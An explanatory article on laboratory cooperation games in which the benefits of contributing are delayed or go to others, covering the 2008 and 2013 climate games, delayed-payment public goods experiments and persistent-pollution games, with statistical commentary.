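# Experiments on Cooperation When the Benefits Come Later or Go to Future Generations

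## What is a collective-risk game, and how can its benefits be delayed?

Cooperation experiments are laboratory games in which members of a small group decide how much real money to give up for the common good. In most, players collect their earnings at the end of the session. Since the early 2010s, researchers have also built games in which a group pays now to prevent a loss, but the benefit comes weeks later, goes to other people, or both. Climate change prompted much of this work, because the people who cut emissions bear the cost immediately and the benefit arrives decades later. Restraint in AI development (slowing, limiting or forgoing the development or release of a system to reduce risk) is similar, because it requires a sacrifice now for a later benefit.

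All these games involve a social dilemma, in which each person gains by not contributing, though all would be better off if everyone contributed. Suppose four people have €10 each and may put any part of it into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally. If all four put in everything, the pot grows from €40 to €80 and each leaves with €20. But a euro in the pot brings only 50 cents back to the person who gave it. Someone who keeps the €10 while the other three put in everything leaves with €25, and the three leave with €15 each. Keeping one's own money while relying on others to contribute is called free-riding. If all four do it, each leaves with the original €10. Economists call this kind of game a public goods game, and the Max Planck Society's announcement *People don't put a high value on climate protection* (2013) describes the same doubling rule as the usual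 pattern.

In another version of the game, contributions are not doubled. Instead, the four players must put in €20 between them or lose whatever they have kept. The €20 is a threshold, the total contribution a group must reach to prevent the loss. (In games where players take from a common pool, the threshold is the total they must not exceed.) The value of a contribution now depends on how much the others put in. If the other three have put in €15, the fourth person's €5 saves everyone's money. If they have already put in €20, the €5 is wasted, and if they have put in only €6, even the fourth person's whole €10 is wasted. Free-riding still pays when the others reach the threshold on their own, but it is no longer always the best choice.

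### The 2008 game

Manfred Milinski and colleagues built a game around such a threshold in *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (2008). Six players start with €40 each and play ten rounds. In each round, every player privately puts €0, €2 or €4 into a "climate account", and then everyone sees what each player gave. The target is €120, half of the group's money. An equal split is €20 per player, or €2 per round, which researchers call the fair share.

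If the account holds €120 at the end, the players keep whatever they have not contributed. If it holds less, a random draw determines whether they all lose everything they have left, and they know the probability of this loss in advance. Nobody gets contributions back in either case. The experimenters put the collected money towards a newspaper advertisement about the climate.

Ten groups played at each of three levels of risk.

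| Chance of losing everything if the group misses the target | Groups that reached the target | Each player keeps, if all pay €20 | Each player expects, if nobody pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €20 | €4 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | €20 | €36 |

The last column is the €40 a player has kept, multiplied by the chance of not losing it. At 90% risk that chance is 10%, so the result is €4. The result is €20 at 50% risk and €36 at 10% risk.

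By these sums, the ten groups that missed the target at 10% risk did not fail economically, because players would leave with €20 each if everyone paid €20 to reach it, but with €36 on average if nobody paid anything. At 50% risk, the two outcomes are worth the same on average. Only at 90% would every player clearly gain from reaching the target, and half the groups still missed it. The sums assume that players care only about average winnings. A person who badly wants to avoid leaving with nothing might prefer a certain €20 even when the risk is low.

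A group can miss a target worth €16 a head partly because, at high risk, both paying and not paying can be stable. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) worked out the game's Nash equilibria, the sets of choices from which no player gains by switching alone. In one of them, nobody contributes. If the other five players give nothing, the sixth has only €40 and cannot reach the €120 target, so any contribution is wasted. At 90% risk, keeping the full €40 is worth €4 on average, and giving €20 would cut that to €2.

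In every other equilibrium the group reaches exactly €120, and there is a limit to how much each player will pay. A player who pays €x keeps €(40 − x). If that player paid nothing instead, the group would miss the target, and the player's €40 would be worth €40 × (1 − p) on average, where p is the risk of losing it. Paying is therefore at least as good as not paying when x is no more than 40 × p. This limit is €36 at 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €4 at 10%. At 10% risk, six players can raise at most €24, so no equilibrium reaches the target. At 50% risk, they can raise exactly €120, so the target can be reached in equilibrium when the risk is 50% or higher.

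Reaching the target can be worthwhile even if the players pay unequal shares. At 90% risk, five players could pay €24 each while the sixth pays nothing. The five would each keep €16, which is still more than an expected €4, and the free-rider would keep €40. Huynh and colleagues also show that a player who pays less than another member of the same group has higher expected earnings than that member, whether or not the group succeeds (unless failure means certain loss). So the players have to settle who pays as well as whether to aim for the target. A perfectly selfish player has good reason to pay the fair share if the others seem sure to pay theirs, but to keep the money if they seem likely to stop short.

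A group does worst when it just misses its target. If a group at 90% risk raises €118, each member has about €20.33 left and a one-in-ten chance of keeping it, which is worth roughly €2 on average. They would have done better to give nothing. Abou Chakra and Traulsen (2012) point out in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* that such near misses were common in the 2008 experiment.

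They also looked at when players pay. In their computer simulations, higher-earning strategies spread through a population over many games. Players who gave their fair share steadily from the start soon lost out. When the risk was high, the winning strategy was to give nothing in the first half of the game and the whole fair share in the second. Early payers have no guarantee that anyone will follow, and waiting lets a player see more of what the others do first. But six players who give nothing for the first five rounds can reach €120 only if each gives the maximum of €4 in every remaining round.

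Huynh and colleagues found the same fragility when AI language models played the game. Groups of six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which contributes almost exactly the fair share each round, never missed the target. When the experimenters replaced one copy with Qwen3-235B, which usually contributes nothing in the last round, only 11 of 30 groups succeeded. Four of the five models tested also contributed about the same at every level of risk above zero, and four of the five kept contributing even when there was no risk of loss. The human groups of 2008 did better when the risk of loss was higher, so it is easier to interpret their contributions as a response to the danger and not just a habit of splitting a bill evenly.

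The figure of five in ten can't bear much weight. In *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, Vicens, Bueno-Guerra and colleagues (2018) repeated the 90% condition with visitors to a fair in Barcelona, and all 24 groups in which everyone started with €40 reached the target. Chance is a poor explanation of the gap, because if both experiments had the same underlying success rate, the five failures among the 34 groups would all fall in the earlier ten only about once in 1,100 tries.

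The players in Barcelona gave more than the fair share from the first rounds and stopped once the target was safe. The 2008 groups lagged behind, and those that succeeded caught up at the end. The players differed too (in Barcelona they were aged 11 to 73), and the Barcelona organisers promised to spend a successful group's money on planting trees. Any of these differences might matter, and comparing the two experiments cannot separate their effects. Comparing conditions within one experiment gives safer evidence, because the recruitment, instructions and sums of money stay the same.

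### Those who pay and those who gain

In the 2008 experiment, players collected their money as soon as the game ended. The environmental scientist Jennifer Jacquet thought this made the results of the early climate games too optimistic. In *Delayed Gratification Hurts Climate Change Cooperation*, Jacquet (2013) wrote that players in these games received the gains from free-riding and the rewards of cooperation at the same time, while outside the laboratory the gains from free-riding often come quickly and the rewards of cooperation can take decades.

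The economist Thomas Schelling had raised a more basic difficulty in 1995. Economists commonly give a future benefit less weight than a present one, partly because people are impatient. Schelling objected that impatience concerns a person's own consumption, as when someone saving for retirement gives up a meal out now to eat better later. Climate policy also has a cost today and a benefit in the future, but the benefit goes to other people. *Discounting Beyond Death* (Voorintholt, 2020) quotes Schelling's description of this as giving up consumption "in order that somebody else at a later time enjoys more consumption".

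If that is right, a measure of people's impatience has no bearing on what they should spend on the climate. Aid to strangers is a better comparison, which Schelling (2000) made explicitly in *Intergenerational and International Discounting*. He reasoned that for at least the first 50 years, developed countries would bear the costs of cutting emissions, while the benefits would go to people in countries that were then undeveloped. He called this a foreign aid programme and concluded that it should compete with direct aid, which could help the very poor of today instead of their much richer descendants. His point about who pays and who benefits doesn't depend on the forecast that those descendants will be much richer.

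Milinski and his colleagues based their 2013 climate game, a descendant of the 2008 one, on a prediction about behaviour from the 1995 essay, as Milinski explains in *People don't put a high value on climate protection*. The reasoning is that people alive now have little motive to act if they make the effort and future generations enjoy the result. They may still act, since people do give to strangers, but the argument implies that patience alone will not be enough and that the outcome depends heavily on generosity.

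### Three ways of delaying the benefit

Experimenters have since changed the timing by paying the same players later, giving the benefit to somebody else, or letting the damage build up over time.

Paying the players later introduces temporal discounting, which means valuing a benefit less because it comes later. Adding this to the 2008 game takes some care, because the money a successful group protects is the same money that its free-riders keep. If the experimenter delayed every payment by a year, and the players valued a euro in a year's time at 50 cents today, the certain €20 would be worth €10 to them and the expected €4 would be worth €2. Both values would halve, so the choice would stay the same. To test the effect of a delay, the designer has to postpone the reward for success but pay out the unspent money at once. The 2013 climate game does this by giving each player two separate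 sums.

*Intertemporal prosocial behavior* (Persson, Tinghög and Västfjäll, 2024) reviews other experiments that added delays to simpler games. In one, a public goods game, players waited an extra year for their private earnings, their share of the common account, both or neither. In another, players of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a two-person game in which each does better by betraying the other, were paid for successive rounds over weeks or months.

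People may value later money less for reasons other than impatience. Persson and colleagues describe recent models in which people form only a rough estimate of what a future reward will be worth to them. The further off the reward, the rougher the estimate and the less weight they give it. They would therefore appear to discount the future even if they had no preference for the present. Participants in a laboratory experiment may also worry that the money will never arrive.

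When a benefit goes to someone else, people value it less the more distant that person is from them, which is called social discounting. The recipients can be a loosely defined group, such as the future public who will enjoy the trees offered in one version of the 2013 game. They can also be the next group of players, as in the intergenerational goods game, where a common pool refills for the next group only if the present group takes no more than a threshold amount. Researchers call each group a generation, though successive generations may be the same age.

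Intergenerational discounting is the combined effect of delay and social distance when the benefit goes to people who live later. *Activating the legacy motive mitigates intergenerational discounting in the climate game* (Hurlstone, Price and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with an experiment that Kimberly Wade-Benzoni published in 2008. University staff received $7 and decided how much to leave for another participant, knowing that the sum left would grow by half. They were told that this person would take part either the same day or in six months, and was either a colleague or a student at a different university. The staff left less when the wait was longer, and also less when the recipient was more distant. They each decided alone, though, so they had no other contributors to free-ride on or to doubt.

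Some evidence supports Schelling's view that discounting for oneself differs from discounting for others. In an experiment by Persson and colleagues, people divided paid work over three weeks. They gave immediate rewards disproportionate weight when choosing for themselves, as people usually do in such studies, but not when choosing for others or between themselves and others.

Schelling also suspected that distance in time matters mainly when it separates our kin from strangers. He could see reasons to prefer a gain in 2025, when his sons would be alive, to the same gain in 2075, but none to prefer helping strangers in 2100 over strangers in 2150. Voorintholt asked 138 Dutch adults to divide 100 lottery tickets among five future generations, each ticket representing a one per cent chance of a standard of living at least as high as their own. In the median answers, the second generation received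 about three quarters as many tickets as the first, and the third about two thirds as many as the second, but the number fell no further for the fourth and fifth.

This fits Schelling's guess, but loosely. The respondents were acquaintances of the author, and the calculation for each later generation leaves out everyone who gave no tickets to the generation before it. By the last step, 80 of the original 135 people remained, so those who cared least about the distant future had largely dropped out.

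Letting damage build up delays the consequences in another way. In a game without accumulation, pollution does harm only in the round when it is released. If it instead stays and each unit costs the group €1 in every round, a unit released in the first of ten rounds costs €10 in all, while one released in the last round costs €1. Early restraint is therefore worth the most, but most of its value arrives later, and players who start to cooperate halfway through still face the pollution released before. Calzolari, Casari and Ghidoni (2018), in *Carbon is forever*, compared games with lasting pollution and a game in which pollution had only an immediate effect. With lasting pollution, cooperation began at a high level and then deteriorated as the stock grew large. This decline can in turn add to the stock that everyone faces in the next round.

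## What happened when the reward for success was paid later or spent on trees?

In the 2013 climate game, as in 2008, six anonymous players who cannot talk to one another have ten rounds to raise €120, but the money at stake is different. Each player has an operating fund of €40, to spend or keep, and a separate endowment of €45 that nobody can touch during the game. The experimenters pay out whatever is left in the operating fund at once, whether or not the group succeeds. The group secures all six endowments if it reaches €120 and loses them with 90% probability if it falls short.

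Jacquet, Hagel and colleagues (2013), in *Intra- and intergenerational discounting in the climate game*, varied the reward for groups that succeeded. In some groups, each player would receive €45 in cash the next day, and in others, seven weeks later. For the remaining groups, the experimenters would spend the endowments on planting oak trees, which absorb carbon dioxide for decades and later provide timber. The players in these groups would receive none of the money.

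An experiment from 2011 suggests that a safe operating fund need not reduce cooperation much, even though it means a player who gives nothing always takes home €40. In the 2008 game, that player would probably have left with nothing if the group failed. In the 2011 experiment, Milinski and colleagues gave some players a safe fund of €40 and an endowment of €60, and every group made up entirely of such players reached €120, according to a review by Hurlstone, Wang and colleagues (2016), *Cooperation studies of catastrophe avoidance*.

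### The payoffs

When the reward is cash paid the next day and all six players pay their fair share of €20, each keeps €20 and receives €45, for a total of €65. If nobody pays, each keeps €40 and has a one-in-ten chance of €45, worth €4.50 on average, for a total of €44.50. Each player is therefore €20.50 better off on average when everyone pays their share than when nobody pays. A player who pays nothing in a group that still succeeds does best, with €85.

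When the reward is spent on trees, each player goes home with €20 if everyone pays the fair share and €40 if nobody pays.

When the reward is next-day cash, a player who cares only about money should pay the last €20 if the other five have paid their shares, because doing so raises the chance of collecting €45 from 10% to 100%. When the reward is spent on trees, that player loses every euro they pay in, whatever the others do. Hurlstone and colleagues describe both full payment and no payment as equilibria of the tree version, but full payment is stable only if the players put some value on the trees. Purely selfish players would have no reason to coordinate or to worry about whether the others will pay.

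At least in the Australian version of the game, Hurlstone and colleagues showed players in the tree condition that they would take home more by paying nothing. The written instructions gave two examples of how a group might play: everyone could pay $20 and take home $20, with the trees planted, or everyone could pay nothing and take home $40. The instructions also gave players reasons to be generous by explaining what the trees would do for the climate and calling the money at risk the endowment of the next generation.

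### Results in Germany and Australia

In the 2013 experiment, seven of the ten groups that were promised cash the next day reached the target. The ten groups contributed €108 on average. *People don't put a high value on climate protection*, the Max Planck Society's announcement, also reports that four of the ten groups that had to wait seven weeks succeeded, and that these ten contributed €83 on average. None of the eleven groups whose reward would be spent on trees reached the target. They contributed €57 on average, or €9.50 a player, which is less than half the fair share.

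Jacquet reports that one tree group contributed €116, one €4 payment short of securing all the trees. Its members kept an average of about €20.67 each, but there was a 90% chance that no trees would be planted. The other ten tree groups contributed only about €51 on average.

Hurlstone and colleagues repeated the next-day and tree conditions at the University of Western Australia, with ten groups in each and the same sums in dollars. The players' average age was 21. If a tree group succeeded, its six endowments would buy 72 trees. The players received a signed letter from the chief investigator promising that the money would go to a reforestation charity.

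| Experiment | Reward for success | Groups that reached the target | Average paid in by a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Cash the next day | 7 of 10 | €108 |
| 2013 | Cash after seven weeks | 4 of 10 | €83 |
| 2013 | Oak trees | 0 of 11 | €57 |
| 2020 | Cash the next day | 9 of 10 | $116.80 |
| 2020 | Trees | 2 of 10 | $77.20 |

In the condition that averaged $116.80, nine of the ten groups raised at least $120, so the tenth must have paid in $88 or less. In the tree condition, the eight groups that failed averaged at most $66.50, so most of them can't have come close to $120.

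In the first round, players made a similar mix of $0, $2 and $4 payments whichever reward they faced. With next-day cash, $2 then became the norm. With trees, players increasingly gave nothing, and this became the most common choice after the third round. The total paid in per round still stayed roughly level, because $4 payments also became slightly more common. Over the whole game, about 29 of the 60 decisions in a tree group were to give nothing, compared with 12 in a next-day group. Jacquet likewise reports that many players in the 2013 tree groups invested at first, so not all tree players started out determined to keep their money. Those who stopped paying may have lost interest, or they may have seen others giving nothing and the group becoming less likely to reach its target.

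A test of whether these results could be luck should count groups rather than individuals, because six people who watch one another's payments do not decide independently. Fisher's exact test is suited to small counts like these. It holds the total number of successes fixed and calculates how often chance alone would divide them between two conditions at least as unevenly as in the experiment.

Chance alone would produce a difference in success between next-day cash and trees as large as the one in the 2013 results about once in a thousand times, and one as large as in the Australian results about five times in a thousand. Across both experiments, 16 of 20 groups succeeded with next-day cash and 2 of 21 with trees, a split so uneven that chance would produce it about six times in a million. Combining the experiments treats German and Australian groups as interchangeable, which they may not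 be, but the effect is clear in each experiment separately, and very few results in this field are as secure.

The seven-week result could be due to chance. If the wait made no difference, about 37% of experiments of this size would still show a gap at least as large as 7 of 10 groups succeeding against 4 of 10. A rough 95% interval for the wait's effect runs from a slight benefit to a fall of about 60 percentage points in the success rate. Average contributions also fell, from €108 to €83, so a real effect is quite possible. An experimenter would need about 42 groups in each condition, or some 500 people, to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 70% to 40%. Hurlstone and colleagues left out this condition, so their experiment does not help show whether a seven-week wait matters.

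The total of ten groups paid after seven weeks comes from the Max Planck announcement. Hurlstone's lecture slides, *Cooperation Studies of Catastrophe Avoidance*, also show four successes but give no total. The total hardly matters to the conclusion, because even with eleven groups, as in the tree condition, chance would still produce a gap this large about one time in five.

Groups whose reward was spent on trees also succeeded less often than groups paid after seven weeks. Four of the ten seven-week groups succeeded and none of the eleven tree groups did, a difference that would happen by chance about 3.5% of the time. This evidence is suggestive, and it fits the judgement of Jacquet and colleagues that the seven-week delay had the weaker effect.

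### An experiment in Pakistan

A later experiment, reported in *Intergenerational and intragenerational preferences in a developing country to avoid climate change* (Alvi, Salman and colleagues, 2023), appears to support the same conclusion. The researchers put 22 students in Islamabad into pairs. Each student received 4,000 rupees and could pay 0, 200 or 400 into a climate account in each of ten rounds. The researchers then doubled each pair's contributions and let the pair choose what to do with the money. Eight pairs took the cash after a week, two took it after seven weeks, and one gave it up to fund tree planting.

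This is weak evidence about cooperation, mainly because of the order of events. The students learned about the three options only after they had made all their contributions. A distant reward could not have discouraged them from paying, since they did not yet know what the reward was. There was also no target to miss and no endowment to lose. The choice at the end does show that most pairs preferred cash to trees. But it says little about the effect of a delay, because a pair choosing between the two cash options would get the same amount from either, and most people would rather have it sooner. (The experimenters would use the money for a climate campaign in the meantime, a local one for the week and a national one for the seven weeks.)

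In a second experiment with 22 other students, five of the eleven pairs chose trees. Alvi and colleagues attribute the increase to motivation, because these students had heard about the dangers of climate change and how much individual choices could matter. But they were also giving their own money, which the experimenters did not double this time, so choosing trees cost less. Based on the average contributions, a pair would have given up about 7,200 rupees by choosing trees in the first experiment but only about 3,350 in the second. With so few pairs, a difference as large as one in eleven versus five in eleven would also arise by chance about 15% of the time.

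### How much would the trees have to be worth?

A player who refuses to pay for trees may still value them but think the contribution is too large for what it buys. If the player's contribution decides the outcome, it is easy to work out how much they must value the trees for paying to make sense.

Suppose the other five players have paid €100 between them and the sixth must decide whether to add the last €20. Without it, the endowments survive with 10% probability. With it, they are certain to survive, so the €20 adds 90 percentage points to the chance that the trees will be planted. Let *v* be the amount of cash that the player would find as valuable as one euro spent on trees. If the player counts only the €45 from his or her own endowment, paying is worthwhile when

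0.9 × 45 × *v* ≥ 20, or *v* ≥ 20 ÷ 40.5 ≈ 0.49.

The player would have to value a euro's worth of trees at 49 cents or more. But the last €20 saves all six endowments, which come to €270. If the player counts all of them, the condition is

0.9 × 270 × *v* ≥ 20, or *v* ≥ 20 ÷ 243 ≈ 0.08.

So 8 cents in the euro is enough.

The figure that applies depends on how the player thinks about the trees. When the reward is cash, a selfish player has good reason to count only €45, because the other €225 goes to other people. When the reward is trees, the climate benefits equally no matter whose endowment paid for them, so someone who wants the trees planted should count all €270. Some players may still have thought mainly of the trees bought with their own endowment. The Australian instructions allowed for both ways of thinking, since they gave both the group's total of 72 trees and the figure of 12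 per player.

At the Australian prices, $20 that decided the outcome would buy about 65 extra trees on average, at 31 cents each. The experimenters put the normal cost at $3.75 a tree. Anyone willing to donate to a tree-planting charity at the normal price should have found this a bargain, if the $20 really did decide the outcome.

That condition is a demanding one. A player deciding in the early rounds doesn't know whether the others will go on paying, and a contribution to a group that falls short saves no trees. If *q* is the probability that the player's €20 will make the difference, the condition for someone who counts all the trees becomes

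*q* × 243 × *v* ≥ 20.

A player who values a euro's worth of trees at 20 cents should pay if *q* is at least 41%. At 10 cents, *q* has to be at least 82%. This calculation simplifies the real game, in which players pay in instalments and can stop when they see others holding back. Still, the zeros in the tree condition can't be used to measure how little people care about the future, because a player who cares a fair amount but has doubts about the group will make the same choice as one who doesn't care at all.

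The same calculation casts some doubt on impatience alone as an explanation for the seven-week result. In that condition, *v* is today's value of a euro paid in seven weeks, and a selfish player whose €20 was certain to be decisive would refuse to pay only if *v* were below 0.49. That player would be extremely impatient, since at the same rate a euro due in a year would be worth about half a cent today.

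Mild impatience can matter, but only for players who are already unsure of the group. A selfish player who will receive cash the next day needs *q* to be at least 49% to contribute. If a euro in seven weeks is worth 90 cents today, the minimum rises to 55%. Someone who put the chance at 52% would contribute in the next-day condition and keep the money in the seven-week one. The others would then see a zero on their screens, which might lower their own estimates. A small loss of value could therefore lead to a large fall in the number of successful groups. This explanation is only a possibility, because nobody in the experiment reported these estimates.

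### What the tree condition changed

Groups that played for trees differed from groups that played for next-day cash in several ways, so the decades that an oak takes to grow may not be the only reason cooperation collapsed in the tree groups. The benefit came much later and went to other people, and Jacquet and colleagues point out that it was spread over far more of them. It also came in another form, which the Long Now Foundation, an organisation that promotes long-term thinking, describes as a different currency from the cash.

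Replacing the cash reward with trees also changes what the other players gain from success. When the reward is cash, success gives €45 to each of five other people in the same session, so a player with no interest in money might still pay for their sake. When the reward is trees, those five people gain no cash from success, and each would be €20 richer if nobody had paid. Any loyalty to the group therefore gave players a reason to pay in the cash conditions and perhaps a reason not to in the tree condition.

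The experiments can't separate these influences. Someone unwilling to give up €20 to plant trees for the neighbours that same afternoon would have behaved just like someone indifferent to the distant future. Only the seven-week condition changed the date and nothing else, and its effect is uncertain. The experiments do establish that groups cooperated much less when their members no longer stood to gain any cash from success. Measuring how much of the drop was due to the wait requires varying the date and the recipient separately, as other experimenters have since done.

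Critics raised a different problem as soon as the study came out. In the *Time* article *Why We Don't Care About Saving Our Grandchildren From Climate Change*, Walsh (2013) took the results as evidence that few people will accept a loss now for their grandchildren's sake. The climate writer Joe Romm (2013) disagreed. In *Study Shows Why We Need A Carbon Tax, Not R&D*, he objected that the players' contributions bought newspaper advertisements encouraging other people to protect the climate, rather than climate protection itself. He thought this a poor investment for anyone worried about climate change, and added that well-informed people know that planting trees will not solve the problem.

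The point about advertisements is correct, but it can't explain the difference between the conditions. Contributions paid for an advertisement in every condition, and the Australian instructions described it in identical words each time. If players thought the advertisement was useless, they had less reason to contribute whatever the reward, yet most groups offered next-day cash still reached the target.

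His doubt about trees is more serious because it applies to only one condition. A player may care a great deal about future generations and still believe that 72 trees will do almost nothing for them. In the break-even calculation, that player has a low *v*, just like someone who doesn't care. The signed letter in Australia made players more likely to believe the trees would be planted, but it could not make them think planting was worthwhile.

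Romm and Walsh also drew opposite policy lessons from the same conclusion. Jacquet and colleagues had argued that international negotiations are unlikely to succeed if only defection brings short-term gains, and that cooperation needs rewards that come soon. Walsh thought this favoured investing in cheap clean energy over making dirty energy more expensive, while Romm thought it favoured a carbon tax with the revenue returned to the public, since research spending is also a cost today for a benefit later. The experiment did not test taxes or subsidies, so the results do not favour either policy. It is also hard to generalise from the laboratory to real negotiations. Jacquet noted in Policy Options that the real parties are countries and companies with unequal resources and influence, and that the costs of climate change fall unevenly on them, whereas the six players were all in the same position.

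Jacquet also pointed out there that the average tree group put €57 into the climate account, although purely selfish players would have put in nothing for the sake of trees. Most of the press coverage overlooked this result. She concluded that these players must have valued something besides their own money, and that researchers needed to find out what it was.

Players may have contributed because of the trees. But the contributions also paid for the advertisement, which some players may have valued, and others may have made a few payments out of habit or politeness, or to see what the rest would do. Neither experiment included groups that played the same ten rounds with no reward and only the advertisement to pay for. If such groups also raised about €57, that would mean the promise of trees had added nothing to contributions.

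## Is it the wait or the change of beneficiary that lowers cooperation?

The 2013 climate game could not separate the effect of the wait from the effect of the change of beneficiary. Other experimenters have made players wait a year for their own money, delayed damage by a few rounds, or replaced the players from one round to the next.

### Waiting a year for one's own money

Kölle and Lauer (2020), in *Understanding Cooperation in an Intertemporal Context*, ran the clearest test of whether a wait lowers cooperation, with 248 students in groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens to keep or put into a common pot, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally among the group. The experimenters paid for kept tokens either the next day or after 12 months, and varied the payment date for shares of the pot in the same way. They set up every bank transfer on the day of the session, which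 made the late payments about as credible as the early ones.

| Kept tokens paid | Share of the pot paid | Average contribution, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Next day | Next day | 9.6 |
| Next day | After 12 months | 4.6 |
| After 12 months | Next day | 16.4 |
| After 12 months | After 12 months | Not reliably different from 9.6 |

Delaying only the benefit cut contributions by about half, and the share of students who gave nothing rose from 22% to 46%. Delaying only the cost raised contributions, with 71% of students contributing everything they had. When students had to wait a year for all their money, they contributed about as much as when there was no wait. In this game, then, a wait lowered cooperation only when the benefit came later than the cost.

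Kölle and Lauer offered students €50 the next day or a larger sum in 12 months. The median student wanted 30% to 32.5% more to wait, which makes a token paid in a year worth about 0.76 today. If all payments come the next day, a contributed token costs the giver 1 and returns 0.5, for a net cost of 0.5. If only the return comes a year late, it is worth 0.38 today, and the net cost rises to 0.62. If both payments come a year late, the giver loses 0.76 and gets back 0.38, so the cost is twice the return, just as it is when both come the next day.

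A purely selfish student would contribute nothing whether the net cost was 0.5 or 0.62. The delay must therefore have discouraged students who were otherwise willing to give something, and it discouraged impatient students most. In the least patient third of the sample, students whose benefits came late gave 6.0 fewer tokens than those who received everything the next day. In the most patient third, the gap was 3.3 tokens, which could be due to chance.

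Students also expected less of one another when the benefits came late. They expected the other members to give about 7 tokens on average and gave only 4.6 themselves, whereas with next-day payment they expected about 10 and gave nearly that much. To separate willingness to give from expectations, Kölle and Lauer also asked students how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the others. In every condition, between 70% and 73% were conditional cooperators, people who cooperate if enough others do. But for any given contribution by the others, students gave about 1.6 tokens less when the benefits came late.

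In a further experiment, Kölle and Lauer found that incentives had to be 92% higher to make up for the delayed benefits. That is about three times the premium the median student wanted for waiting a year for a personal payment. A group may need a larger premium because each member is impatient and also expects the others to cooperate less. The abstract of the journal version, *Understanding Cooperation in an Intertemporal Context* (Kölle, 2024), reports the same main effects but not the 92% figure.

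Kölle and Lauer cite a classroom experiment by Deck and Jahedi (2015) in which delaying the benefits by only two weeks significantly reduced cooperation. This makes it more plausible that the seven-week wait in the 2013 climate game also reduced cooperation.

### Damage that arrives later in the game

Damage can also come late because pollution accumulates, as it did in the games of Calzolari and colleagues. In every round, four players each chose to emit from 1 to 18 units. Emitting earned the player tokens, though fewer for each additional unit, and the damage fell equally on all four. Every round had a 92% chance of being followed by another, so a game was expected to last 12.5 rounds.

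The pollution in any round is

stock this round = σ × stock last round + this round's emissions,

where σ is the share of old pollution that remains. The experimenters compared σ = 0, where pollution vanishes after one round, with σ = 0.5 and σ = 1, where it never disappears. They also adjusted the damage per unit so that its expected total was always the same. A unit that vanishes costs the group 33.375 tokens immediately. A unit that lasts for ever costs 2.67 tokens a round, which over 12.5 rounds also comes to 33.375.

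The group earns most if each player emits 3 units a round. Players who care only about their own earnings would each emit 12 in the simplest equilibrium. The first three rounds with lasting pollution would look like this.

| Round | Stock if each emits 3 | Loss per player | Stock if each emits 12 | Loss per player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 8 | 48 | 32 |
| 2 | 24 | 16 | 96 | 64 |
| 3 | 36 | 24 | 144 | 96 |

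Emitting 12 units instead of 3 earns a player about 139 tokens more per round. By the third round, it has raised each player's loss by only 72 tokens, so heavy polluters still come out ahead. The extra loss first exceeds the extra income in round 6, and the players' total earnings do not fall behind until round 11. If pollution vanished after each round, the same choice would raise everyone's loss by 300 tokens from the start, and players would easily see that it was a mistake.

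If all four players emit 12 units for two rounds and then cut back to 3, the stock in the third round is 108 and each player loses 72 tokens, compared with 24 if they had emitted 3 units all along.

Average emissions were not higher when pollution lasted, although by these calculations lasting pollution should tempt people to emit more. Players emitted an average of 9.4 units when pollution vanished, 8.8 when half of it remained and 8.5 when all of it remained. Calzolari and colleagues had already concluded in a 2016 working paper that persistence did not reduce average cooperation. However, the final estimate, that emissions were 0.6 units lower with lasting pollution, is imprecise. Its 95% interval runs from about 2.6 units lower to 1.4 units higher, and the selfish and best levels are only 9 units apart.

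The averages do not show how emissions changed over the rounds. In the first round, players emitted 6.4 units when pollution was permanent and 8.3 when it vanished, so the prospect of lasting damage seems to have made them more careful. Emissions then rose faster when pollution was permanent. By the final round, 19 of 60 groups (32%) with permanent pollution averaged more than 15 units per player, which is more than even a selfish player should choose, compared with 9 of 45 groups (20%) when pollution vanished.

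An extra unit of emissions does the same harm however large the stock of pollution is, so the payoffs give players no reason to emit more as the stock grows. Calzolari and colleagues suggest that some players treat the stock as a signal, cooperating while it is low and giving up once it is too high. Others may have been retaliating against group members who raised their emissions. Because the stock grows over the rounds, these explanations are hard to separate.

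In *Climate change*, Ghidoni, Calzolari and Casari (2017) removed the accumulation and made all the damage arrive two rounds late. A game has an 85% chance of lasting two more rounds (0.92 × 0.92), so they raised the damage from 33.375 to 39.432 tokens per unit to keep the expected loss unchanged. In another condition, the damage was immediate but random. Each player could lose 830 tokens in an accident, and every unit the group emitted raised the risk by about one percentage point. The risk per round was about 12% if everyone emitted 3 units and about 48% if everyone emitted 12.

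Average emissions were 7.9 units with late damage and 8.5 with random damage, compared with 9.4 when damage was immediate and certain. Late damage did not make players emit more overall, and it may have led them to emit less. Emissions in these groups started low but rose by about 0.09 units a round. At that rate, the initial advantage of about 1.3 units would disappear after about 14 rounds.

The two comparisons are not fully independent because both use the same immediate-damage groups that Calzolari and colleagues used, so anything unusual about those groups would affect both. Each condition also had only three sessions, and the late-damage sessions took place ten months after those with immediate, certain damage.

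Ghidoni and colleagues offer a reason to worry about the upward trend. Some players responded to other players' emissions, but some responded to the damage they suffered, and with a two-round delay this second group would notice a breach of cooperation late. When damage is immediate, the threat of retaliation can in theory sustain the best outcome if the chance of another round is at least 30%. That minimum rises to about 70% when damage is late, and to 84% if players react only to damage. The actual chance was 92%, so cooperation was possible in every condition. A longer delay or a lower chance of another round might have changed that.

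In both experiments, "later" meant later in the same session, so players had to think ahead but did not have to wait months for money. This probably explains why the results differ from those of Kölle and Lauer, since people can cope with consequences that arrive a few rounds late and still be unwilling to pay today for a reward next year.

### Early losses and uncertain deadlines

If distant damage is easy to ignore, a little damage early on might persuade people to act. Milinski and Innocenti (2026), in *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*, tested this with 90 groups of six students in Nottingham. All played the 2008 game in pounds, with a 90% risk of losing everything if the group missed £120. In 60 of the groups, the account also had to reach £24, £48, £72 and £96 by the end of rounds 2, 4, 6 and 8. Each time a group missed one of these targets,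 every member lost money. In 30 groups the loss was always £1, and in the other 30 it rose from £1 to £4, £8 and finally £16.

Keeping to the schedule cost nothing extra, because the same payments counted towards the final target. Even so, only nine of the 30 groups facing £1 losses and 12 of the 30 facing rising losses met all four early targets. Contributions rose before some deadlines and then fell. Groups facing early losses reached the final £120 target about as often as groups without them.

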